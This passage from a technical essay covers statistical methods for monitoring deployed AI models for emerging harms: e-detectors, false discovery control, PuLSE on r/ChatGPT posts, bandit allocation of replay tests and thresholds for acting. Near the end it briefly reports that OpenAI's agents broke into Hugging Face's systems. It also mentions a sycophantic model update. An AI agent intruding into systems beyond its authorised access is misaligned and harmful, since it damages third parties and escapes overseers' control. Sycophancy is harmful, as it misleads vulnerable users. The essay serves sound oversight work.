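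The average time between false alarms also gives little indication of when they will occur. A rule that had an even chance of raising a false alarm on the first day, and otherwise waited two years, would average one year between false alarms. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) makes this objection and adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by fixed dates. E-detectors already meet such a limit. With an alarm threshold of $b$, the probability of a false alarm within $n$ weeks is at most $n/b$, which follows from applying the definition of an e-detector at week $n$ or at the alarm, whichever comes first. With a threshold of 52, the probability for the first ten weeks is at most about 19%. According to *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026), e-detectors correspond exactly to the alarm rules with this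 stronger guarantee, and a weaker version of e-detectors covers every rule that controls only the average.

A team that wants to keep the 5% limit can give the accounts unequal starting money that adds up to at most \$1. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) suggest $1/(j(j+1))$ for account $j$. The drawback, as Shin and colleagues point out, is that the wait grows with the logarithm of the date the harm begins. The table compares average waits in the medication example, counting only the account opened when the harm began and ignoring overshoot.

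| Method | Harm begins in week 1 | After ten quiet weeks | After two quiet years | Promise on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, threshold 20 | 2.6 weeks | 20 weeks | 187 weeks | 5% risk of ever having one |
| Weekly accounts, shrinking money, threshold 20 | 3.2 weeks | 6.9 weeks | 10.7 weeks | 5% risk of ever having one |
| Weekly accounts of \$1, threshold 52 | 3.4 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 3.4 weeks | At least a year apart on average |

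The shrinking version is a good default for a theme where a false alarm would have serious consequences. It keeps the original guarantee and delays detection by less than a week if the harm was there from the start.

### Watching 100 themes

If a team runs 100 detectors with a threshold of 52 each, it may get up to 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. To limit the total to one a year, the team has to raise every threshold to 5,200. This increases the average wait from 3.4 weeks to about seven and a half, the same four-week increase as with the earlier Bonferroni correction for 100 hypotheses.

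Controlling the false discovery rate is harder. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that no procedure with a finite average run length can control it in the usual sense. If nothing is wrong anywhere and the team reports at the first alarm, every finding in the report is false, however long the alarm took. They propose limiting the *error over patience* instead, which is the false discovery rate divided by the expected length of monitoring. If a team wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% in whatever it reports within a year, it limits the error over patience to $0.05/52$ per week.

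The *e-d-BH* procedure applies the e-BH rule to the detectors. With $K$ themes and a limit of $\alpha$ per week, it finds the largest $r$ for which $r$ detectors have reached $K/(\alpha r)$. For 100 themes and the one-year plan, a single signal requires a detector to reach 104,000, which takes about ten weeks in the medication example. For ten signals, each detector must reach 10,400, which takes about eight weeks. As with e-BH, a signal can later disappear, and each detector must stay valid when the team looks at all the themes before stopping.

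SHEREF, the method in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025), lets the team add and remove themes during monitoring. It divides each Shiryaev-Roberts sum by the time elapsed, which turns the sum into an e-value, and then applies e-BH. The correction depends on the largest number of themes active at one time, so a team that never watches more than 100 at once can replace them indefinitely. This allows far more replacement than the budget rules for a growing list, under which a dropped hypothesis keeps its share of the budget. SHEREF can allow this because its false discovery rate guarantee covers only the signals standing on a date fixed in advance, such as the first of each month, and not a report issued on the day an alarm goes off.

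Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these methods on 100 simulated streams over 400 time steps. In some runs, 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. The table shows how often each method raised any alarm when nothing changed, and the average number of steps it needed to identify 80% of the changed streams.

| Method | False alarm within 400 steps | 10 changes | 50 changes |
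|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors, no correction for 100 streams | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| Bonferroni version | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |

SHEREF did well here even outside its guarantee. An older method with a similar guarantee for fixed dates, when used to report at its first alarm, gave a false alarm in 91% of the runs without any change. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that when thresholds rise over time, as SHEREF's do, the delay in detecting a late change can be long because the threshold is already high.

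### Restarting at each model release

A developer knows when it changed the model, so it can restart the test on that date with the evidence set to 1. Then, if the update caused the harm, reports from before the update don't reduce the evidence for it.

However, each restart needs its own share of the budget, because the risk of a false alarm adds up over restarts as it does over yearly resets. If there are ten releases a year, dividing a single 5% budget equally among them raises the threshold to 200 and the wait to about 920 reports, or 4.6 weeks, and leaves nothing for an eleventh release. If release $i$ instead gets a share proportional to $1/i^2$, the wait for the tenth release would be seven weeks, about the same as with the shrinking accounts after ten quiet weeks.

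A restart can also discard useful evidence. If the evidence has reached 15 when a minor release comes out, resetting it to 1 means the test needs about 470 more reports. It is safer to leave the old test running and start a second one alongside it. If the budget is split in half between them, each test needs about 120 more reports.

A team also needs a detector that starts afresh every week, because restarting one at each release does not help detect harms that begin at other times. Such harms can begin when new groups of users arrive, when users' habits change, or when the system prompt changes, which an outside team may never hear about.

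### Three years of r/ChatGPT in hindsight

The r/ChatGPT study is the fullest attempt so far to find such changes in what the public writes about an AI product. Dai and colleagues analysed the forum's posts twice, first looking back over the whole period and then as if they were arriving day by day.

They collected posts from December 2022 to November 2025 and excluded deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, which left 137,154 posts by 89,346 users. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of these posts, giving more weight to posts that drew votes and comments. It learned 128 features, with up to four active per post. A language model described each feature, and they removed 42 that were generic, very rare, or about images or product releases. For each of the other 86, a language model classified every post three times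 by whether the feature applied, and they used the majority result.

They then smoothed each feature's daily share over 30 days and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases:

$$\lambda(t)=\beta_0+\sum_j\gamma_j\max(0,\,t-\tau_j).$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the date of release $j$ and $\gamma_j$ is the change in slope on that date. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and counted a bend as stable if it appeared in at least half of the resamples.

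Most of the changes they found reflect a novelty becoming routine. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, and posts about education fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. Over the same period, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both of these rising trends show a stable change in slope on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The two themes are less alike than they sound, since only 364 posts fell under both, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship.

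In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new model or about lost conversations. At least 30% of these posts involved emotional engagement, while an OpenAI working paper put such uses at about 2% of ChatGPT messages. A type of use can therefore be much more common in complaints than in overall use.

The date of the bend is approximate. The candidate dates on either side of 13 May 2024 were 10 January and 30 July, so a rise that began in March or June would probably also have been dated to 13 May. Resampling the posts can't reveal this uncertainty, because every resample uses the same twelve dates. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and they note that ChatGPT's memory feature had come out in April 2024.

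### PuLSE, the real-time version

PuLSE (*Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation*) is a monitoring method built for the second analysis. It starts with 64 features learned from the forum's first 16 weeks and runs two kinds of betting test on each day's posts.

One test checks whether the features still describe the forum. Its null hypothesis is that the autoencoder's reconstruction error on new posts is at most 1.05 times its error on the posts it learned from. When the test rejects this hypothesis, PuLSE learns a new set of features from all posts so far. This happened three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The budget rule, a special case of e-LOND, limits the expected share of unnecessary retrainings to 10%. A new test starts only after the last one has given a signal, so the number of signals grows with the number of tests and the significance levels hardly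 fall. The null hypothesis is slightly inaccurate because a model nearly always does worse on posts it hasn't seen, and Dai and colleagues rely on the 5% tolerance to cover the difference.

The other test follows individual themes. Its null hypothesis is that a theme's future share is at most 1.05 times its average share up to the day the test began. The team can add or remove themes at any time, and a Bonferroni correction covers those it is tracking at the time. This limits the probability of a false alert about any of them to 10% in each period between changes to the set. When one theme replaces another, it takes over the old theme's part of the 10%, so the risk accumulates across periods and could reach 72% after twelve.

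The table gives the dates of the alerts, depending on when the test began and how many tests the correction allowed for.

| Theme | Test began | Alert with 1 test | With 3 tests | With 64 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI as a therapist or confidant | 24 Apr 2024 | 20 Oct 2024 | 29 Oct 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 |
| Gratitude towards ChatGPT | 23 Sep 2023 | 25 Oct 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 | 5 Jan 2025 |
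| Gratitude towards ChatGPT | 4 Mar 2024 | 26 Oct 2024 | 13 Nov 2024 | 7 Jan 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | 23 Sep 2023 | 19 Dec 2024 | 19 Feb 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | 4 Mar 2024 | 29 Nov 2024 | 10 Jan 2025 | 17 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | 23 Sep 2023 | 1 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | 4 Mar 2024 | 30 Dec 2024 | 8 Feb 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 |

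For medical advice and for AI consciousness, the test that began five months later raised its alert three to five weeks earlier than the other test. This is consistent with the earlier test having lost evidence in quiet months, although the two tests also used different past averages as baselines. Correcting for 64 tests delayed the therapy alert by eight weeks and one of the medical advice alerts by more than five months.

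The therapy alert came 169 days after the release of GPT-4o, and the test's design may explain part of that delay. PuLSE places one bet a day on the theme's share and never stakes more than 1. In the medication example, a share two percentage points above the limit would then multiply the evidence by at most 1.02 a day, so reaching 20 would take about five months. Such bets can safely use a much larger stake, up to one divided by the tolerated share. With a higher cap, PuLSE might well have raised its alert earlier.

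### How much the October alert proves

Dai and colleagues already knew about the sycophantic update when they developed PuLSE and chose the therapy theme, and they acknowledge that people in 2024 might not have thought to monitor gratitude. The column for 64 tests is the fairest answer to this objection, because a team monitoring every feature would not have had to guess the right one. In that column, the therapy alert would have come on 17 December 2024, still four months before the update.

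But such a team would have had other alerts too. Posts about hallucinations grew eightfold over the three years, and posts about ChatGPT's memory grew nearly fourfold. The study doesn't report how many of the 64 features would have raised an alert by December, so it is hard to say whether therapy would have stood out.

A 5% tolerance is also tight for data like these. A theme with 500 past posts has a sampling error of about 4.5% in its average. When some themes shrink, the shares of all the others rise. Posts about programming, education and users' own projects together fell from about 14% of posts to 4.5%. A change in forum policy partly explains the fall in posts about users' own projects. If the themes didn't overlap, this combined decline alone would raise every other theme's share by about 11%. That can't explain a roughly fivefold increase in posts about therapy, but it could trigger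 alerts about themes in which nothing has happened.

The people who post are also not typical users, since Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. But the trend doesn't come from a handful of enthusiasts. About half of each day's posts are by people posting there for the first time, and only 32 users posted more than 50 times.

The biggest gap is between what people post and whether they are harmed. People post about what seems new or moving to them, which is presumably why programming posts declined while programmers kept using ChatGPT. One in five of the posts about therapy alone also told a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. A rising share of therapy posts would have been a good reason to examine how GPT-4o talked to distressed people, but OpenAI could not have learned from it whether the model was hurting them. OpenAI's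 August 2024 system card for GPT-4o already had a short section on emotional reliance, so the alert would have added evidence that the behaviour was becoming more common.

### When the features or the labeller are retrained

Retraining keeps a monitoring system up to date, but it breaks the continuity of its counts. When PuLSE learned new features on 18 April 2025, the feature for medical topics disappeared. A team using that feature to track medication advice would have seen its counts stop a week before the sycophantic update came out.

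Even retraining on the same data can change the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on the internal activity of language models, changing only the random starting point. In one case, only 30% of 131,000 features were shared between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that recurring features carry most of the useful information, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. An autoencoder with 64 or 128 features, trained on embeddings of posts, is probably more stable, but a team should still worry that a feature for a rare harm won't recur.

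Dai and colleagues match old features to new ones by running both sets on the same posts and comparing which posts activate each feature. They shuffle the activations to find out how much similarity arises by chance. An old feature may have one counterpart, split into several, merge with others or have no counterpart. This helps identify what has changed, but it doesn't make the two series interchangeable, because a matched feature can still cover more or fewer posts than its predecessor.

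A team can avoid much of this problem by using the features only to propose hypotheses and leaving the counting to a separate labeller. The team then mainly needs to be careful with the labeller.

When a new labeller arrives, the team can have it relabel past reports from a quiet period to get a new reference share. If the labelled share is 2%, then 2,000 old reports give a 95% range of about 1.4% to 2.6%. Narrowing the range to within 0.2 points of the estimate would take nearly 20,000 reports, or about two years' worth. The team uses the new labels only to set the reference share and does not count the old evidence again.

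The team can also *run both labellers in parallel* for a while. Suppose that over eight weeks, both flag the same 70 of 1,600 reports, the old one alone flags another 10, and the new one alone flags another 26. The old labeller has then flagged 5% of the reports and the new one 6%. If each were equally likely to flag a report that the other did not, the new one would account for 26 or more of the 36 disputed reports only about 0.6% of the time, so the new labeller does flag more. Because both read the same reports, the difference is about half as noisy as a comparison between two separate periods. A person can also read the 36 disputed reports in an hour to see which labeller is right.

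For tests already under way, it is simplest to keep the old labeller until they finish and use the new one only for new hypotheses. But if the old labeller runs on another company's language model, the company may withdraw the model before a test ends, so it is worth starting the parallel run of both labellers as soon as the company announces a retirement date.

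## Choosing what to investigate and when to act

Investigations take people's time. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to judge an answer, 300 answers take 50 hours. Although a team has no control over which complaints arrive, it can choose which prompts to replay, so it has to divide those 300 tests among its open hypotheses.

### Treating hypotheses as slot machines

A monitoring team choosing which hypothesis to test next faces what statisticians call a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each one only by playing it. For the team, each hypothesis is a machine, each replay test is a play, and a harmful answer is a payout. The team wants to use as few tests as possible to find the hypotheses whose tests produce harmful answers more often than it tolerates.

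Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, give a rule for choosing the next test. For each hypothesis $i$ that has not yet given a signal, the team computes an upper limit

$$\hat\mu_i+\phi(T_i),$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the share of harmful answers so far and $T_i$ is the number of tests. It then tests the hypothesis with the highest limit. For yes-or-no results, the margin used in their simulations becomes

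$$\phi(t)=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\frac1\delta+6\ln\ln\frac1\delta+3\ln\ln\frac{et}{2}}{t}},$$

with $\delta$ at 5%. A hypothesis can have a high limit because many answers were harmful or because the team has barely tested it. Testing it shrinks the margin, so a hypothesis that keeps producing harmless answers soon falls behind the others.

After each test, the team uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to identify which hypotheses are signals, with p-values that stay valid however often they are checked. Suppose $k$ of $n$ hypotheses are real harms, each above the tolerated level by $\Delta$. Ignoring constants and very slowly growing terms, the rule finds most of them in about $n/\Delta^2$ tests, while splitting tests equally among the hypotheses takes about $(n/\Delta^2)\ln(n/k)$. The rule needs fewer tests because a harmless hypothesis has to be tested only until it looks unpromising,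 which leaves the long runs of tests for the few that look real. In simulations, the rule needed at most about a third as many tests as an equal split. Optimizely, a company that runs website experiments, put a version of the rule into use.

Choosing tests by past results makes the p-values depend on one another. Jamieson and Jain's proof requires a nominal level of about 0.12% to guarantee a false discovery rate of 5%, but they recommend using 5% in practice because they suspect the proof is too cautious. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) relaxes the required level to about 0.87% for independent results. It also shows that the e-value version, e-BH, needs no correction, no matter how the team chooses its tests or when it stops. In the paper's simulations, e-BH needed about as many tests as the p-value version, or fewer.

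### Three hypotheses and 300 tests

Suppose the team has three open hypotheses about the updated model: that it gives harmful medication advice, that it flatters users who propose risky plans, and that it invents court cases. The team has written a set of difficult prompts for each hypothesis and tolerates harmful answers to up to 10% of them. The model's true rate of harmful answers is 18% for medication and 10% for each of the other two, but the team doesn't know this.

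The team bets on a rate of 20%, so each harmful answer doubles the evidence and each harmless one multiplies it by 8/9. With three hypotheses and a false discovery rate of 5%, the team needs evidence of at least 60 to declare a single signal. The table shows the result if harmful answers occur at exactly their true rates.

| Hypothesis | Tests, equal split | Evidence | Tests, upper-limit rule | Evidence |
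|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication advice | 100 | 17 | 150 | 69 |
| Flattery | 100 | 0.03 | 75 | 0.06 |
| Invented court cases | 100 | 0.03 | 75 | 0.06 |

After 40 tests of each, the margin is 32 percentage points, so the upper limits are 50% for medication and 42% for the other two, and the rule favours medication. By the time medication has had 150 tests and the others 68 each, all three limits are about 35%. Medication then gives a signal and is tested no further, and the last 14 tests go to the other two. An equal split would have needed about 450 tests to get the same signal.

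Actual runs would vary a lot, and with only three hypotheses the saving is modest. The 75 tests of flattery also don't show that it is harmless, because its upper limit is still 34%. Jamieson and Jain point out that no procedure of this kind can confirm that every harm has been found, since one could be just above the tolerated level. It can only put a bound on how far above that level an undiscovered harm might be.

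The rule also doesn't account for severity. It is designed to find the hypotheses with the highest failure rates, and a hypothesis about a rare but deadly error may not be among them. A team can set aside part of its testing time for severe harms, just as it can reserve part of its error budget for them.

### Biased averages and valid e-values

When past results influence how many tests a hypothesis gets, the observed failure rate is a biased estimate of the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and the team tries a second prompt only if the first answer was harmful. It will record a rate of 0% in 90% of cases, 50% in 9% and 100% in 1%. These average 5.5%, because the team never runs the further tests that could correct a low first result.

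Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that such averages come out too low under fairly natural conditions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, consider that title misleading for practitioners, because the proof covers only a hypothesis and an end date that the team fixed beforehand. They derive a general formula for the bias:

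$$\mathbb E[\hat\mu_i]-\mu_i=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu_i,T_i)}{\mathbb E[T_i]}.$$

If high averages lead to more tests, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low on average. If the team stops as soon as results look bad, high averages come with fewer tests and the estimate is too high on average. For example, a team that stops at the first harmful answer will report a rate of 25.6% on average when the true rate is 10%. Reporting only the hypothesis with the worst results also pushes the estimate up. A team using the upper-limit rule may do all of these things, so it can't tell from the rule alone whether its estimate is too high or too low.

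E-values don't have this problem. Take the team that stops at the first harmful answer, and let the null be a rate of 10%. With the multipliers from the example, the expected evidence when it stops is

$$\sum_{k\ge1}0.1\cdot0.9^{k-1}\cdot2\cdot\Big(\frac89\Big)^{k-1}=0.2\sum_{k\ge1}0.8^{k-1}=1,$$

which is all that an e-value requires. In the betting game, the gambler may choose which table to play next from everything he has seen. No table is in his favour if its null is true, and his winnings at the tables he skips stay the same.

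The team still has to draw the prompts within each topic at random. If someone picks the ones that look most likely to fail, the 10% limit no longer applies to the next answer. An e-value measures the strength of the evidence, not the failure rate. To estimate the rate, the team can run a fixed number of new prompts after the signal and average only those results.

### Searching for failures

A replay uses prompts that somebody has already written. An active search writes new ones and uses the results to decide where to look next. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, built a system that divides its effort between *Macro* search, which tries topics unlike those it has covered, and *Micro* search, which tries small variations on a question it has already asked. It organizes the questions into a tree and chooses where to add the next one with a bandit rule,

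$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $N(v)$ is how often it has expanded question $v$, $\hat p(v)$ is the share of those attempts that found a failure, $u$ is the question one level up, and $\beta$ sets how much it favours less explored questions.

In ProbeLLM, a language model writes each question and finds the right answer by searching the web or running code. A judge model compares the tested model's answer with the right one. GPT-5.2 fills both roles in the main experiments. ProbeLLM then clusters the failures by subject and type of error. To describe a cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures, some at the edge of the cluster, and the most similar questions that the tested model got right. Comparing these helps it avoid describing the weakness too broadly.

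The experiments covered 12 models, mostly small or no longer current, and started from questions in five public benchmarks. The models answered between 31% and 90% of the generated questions incorrectly, depending on the model and benchmark. The share of effort spent on Macro search ranged from 27% to 82%, with no consistent relation to the error rate. Each test cost less than \$0.10. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had error rates of 71% to 90% on ProbeLLM's questions, compared with 38% to 67% on questions from AutoDetect, an earlier search method.

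ProbeLLM also found more kinds of failure than the existing benchmarks did. Failures on the benchmarks formed 2 clusters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, while those from ProbeLLM formed 11 and 19. Some of the extra clusters may come from the method itself, since small variations on one question tend to form small, tight clusters. Between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found fitted no cluster. The system also needs questions with a checkable answer, so it could look for wrong doses but not for flattery.

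These percentages don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the system deliberately returns to areas where it has found failures. Suppose 1% of medication questions are about tapering off a drug, and the assistant answers 60% of those harmfully and 0.5% of the rest. In ordinary use, about 1.1% of its medication answers would be harmful. A search that spends 80% of its tests on tapering would find harmful answers in 48% of its tests. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the team needs to know how often people ask about tapering, or it can judge a random sample of real conversations.

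The search is still worth running because a random sample of 500 medication questions would contain about five on tapering, too few to see a pattern. The team then has to use new prompts to test whatever the search finds.

### How certain to be before acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the harm is real, given everything the team knows. If the team acts and there is no harm, it pays the cost of a false alarm, $C_F$. If it doesn't act and the harm is real, it pays the cost of a missed harm, $C_M$, meaning the damage that acting would have prevented, minus the cost of acting. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)C_F$ and the expected cost of waiting is $pC_M$. Acting is better when $pC_M>(1-p)C_F$, or

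$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

In the medication example, the team could add a warning to medication answers, roll back the update, or withdraw medication advice altogether. The losses below are invented, and only their ratios matter.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed harm | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the milder action above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | n/a |
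| Rollback | 10 | 40 | 20% | 31% |
| Withdrawal | 500 | 50 | 91% | 98% |

A needless warning mildly annoys people. A needless rollback undoes the update's improvements, and a needless withdrawal sends everyone with a medication question elsewhere, perhaps to a worse source. The last column applies the same formula to the differences between two actions. Rolling back instead of warning adds 9 to the loss if there is no harm and subtracts 20 if there is, so it is better when the probability of harm is above 9/29, or 31%.

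After the week with ten complaints, Bayes' rule gave a 28.9% probability that the update had made the model worse. That justifies a warning but not a rollback. After the replay, the probability was 97.4%, which justifies a rollback but is just below the level that would justify a withdrawal. The sceptic who started at 2% ended at 83% and would also choose a rollback, so nobody has to settle the disagreement about the probability before acting.

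A p-value can't replace $p$ in this rule, because it is calculated on the assumption that there is no harm. The probability of harm also depends on how common real harms are among the hypotheses the team tests. The weekly test gives a false signal 4% of the time and detects the example's increase 42% of the time. If 10 of 100 hypotheses are real harms, the test gives about 4.2 true signals and 3.6 false ones, so 54% of signals are correct. If only one is real, less than 10% are correct. With the costs in the table, the rule leads to a rollback in the first case and only a warning in the second, although the test and its threshold are the same.

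If an e-value is a likelihood ratio, the team can multiply the prior odds of a hypothesis by it to get the new odds. An e-value of 20 raises a prior probability of 10% to 69%, and a prior probability of 1% to 17%. But if the ratio comes from complaint counts alone, the team still has to rule out other explanations for the complaints, such as a press story.

Agreeing on how bad an unnecessary rollback or a missed harm would be is harder than agreeing on the arithmetic. A developer that counts only its own losses will wait too long to act, because it bears much of the loss from an unnecessary rollback, while users bear most of the loss from a missed harm.

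Only the developer can roll back an update. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a hospital that finds a pattern of errors in an AI scribe sends feedback to the company and gives its clinicians guidelines for using the product.

When a developer can repair the model, it makes sense to try the least invasive repair first. EvalRx, the diagnostic system from Liu and colleagues, starts by rewriting prompts. If that fails, it adds tools or extra steps around the model, then adjusts the model's internal computations as it runs. Retraining comes last and needs a person's approval. EvalRx can reserve a set of cases for a final comparison, and it keeps a repair only if the repaired model beats the unchanged one without other behaviour becoming unacceptably worse.

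### How one company resolved its complaints

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) follows complaints about Hyperscribe, which listens to appointments and updates the patient's electronic chart, through to their outcomes. Its maker, Canvas Medical, collected 107 comments from clinicians between September and December 2025. The largest group, 42, was about missing or incomplete chart entries, such as a treatment plan of a single sentence. Eight were about words attributed to the wrong speaker. In one case, Hyperscribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Another 26 contained praise.

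The company sorted the outcomes of its investigations into six categories. Shah and colleagues don't report overall shares, but their breakdown by theme lists 19 outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Number | Share of the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer education | The product worked as designed, but the clinician expected something else | 7 | 37% |
| Improvement made | Engineers changed a prompt or the code | 6 | 32% |
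| Customization request | The practice needed its own settings | 4 | 21% |
| Feature request | The product needed a new capability | 2 | 11% |
| Customer input requested | The complaint was unclear, so the team asked for details | 0 | 0% |
| Investigation issue created | The problem needed longer technical research | 0 | 0% |

Only 19 outcomes are listed for the 107 comments, and they may not be typical of the rest. Still, fewer than a third of the listed outcomes were repairs. A team that treats every complaint as a malfunction will overestimate how much there is to fix. But the vendor decided when its own product was working as designed, and five of the seven "customer education" outcomes were about notes with too much or too little detail, which a clinician might reasonably call a fault.

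Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for Canvas Medical, take this as evidence that acting on feedback improved the product. Complaints about speakers nearly stopped after engineers rewrote the relevant prompt and changed the speech-recognition provider. But the sample is small, and clinicians who gave up on the product would also have stopped complaining. In the company's separate tests on 823 cases, the median score stayed at about 84% through three rounds of changes to prompts and structure, then rose to about 95% when newer language models replaced the old ones.

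### When one event is enough

Shah and colleagues illustrate the sixth category with a case in which one patient's data contaminated another's chart and the cause was unclear. No hospital would wait for enough of these cases to reach a threshold. For most complaints, though, one person's bad experience doesn't necessarily mean that the system has a problem, as Dai and colleagues say. Counting is appropriate when some level of failure is tolerable and investigators need to know whether the system exceeds it. When the tolerated level is zero, one verified event disproves the null hypothesis, so investigators don't need to estimate a rate before acting.

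Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

When one verified case is enough to justify action, the team checks that the logs are genuine, that the system caused the event, and that separate reports don't describe the same occurrence. It also helps to list in advance which events need only one verified case, since people under pressure can otherwise argue that any single event was a fluke. In the cost formula, a very large $C_M$ pushes the threshold for acting close to zero, so the team may have to restrict the system before it finishes checking.

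Counting how often the event occurs becomes useful again after a repair. If 1,000 independent attempts to reproduce the event all fail, the 95% upper limit on its rate under those conditions is still about 0.3%.
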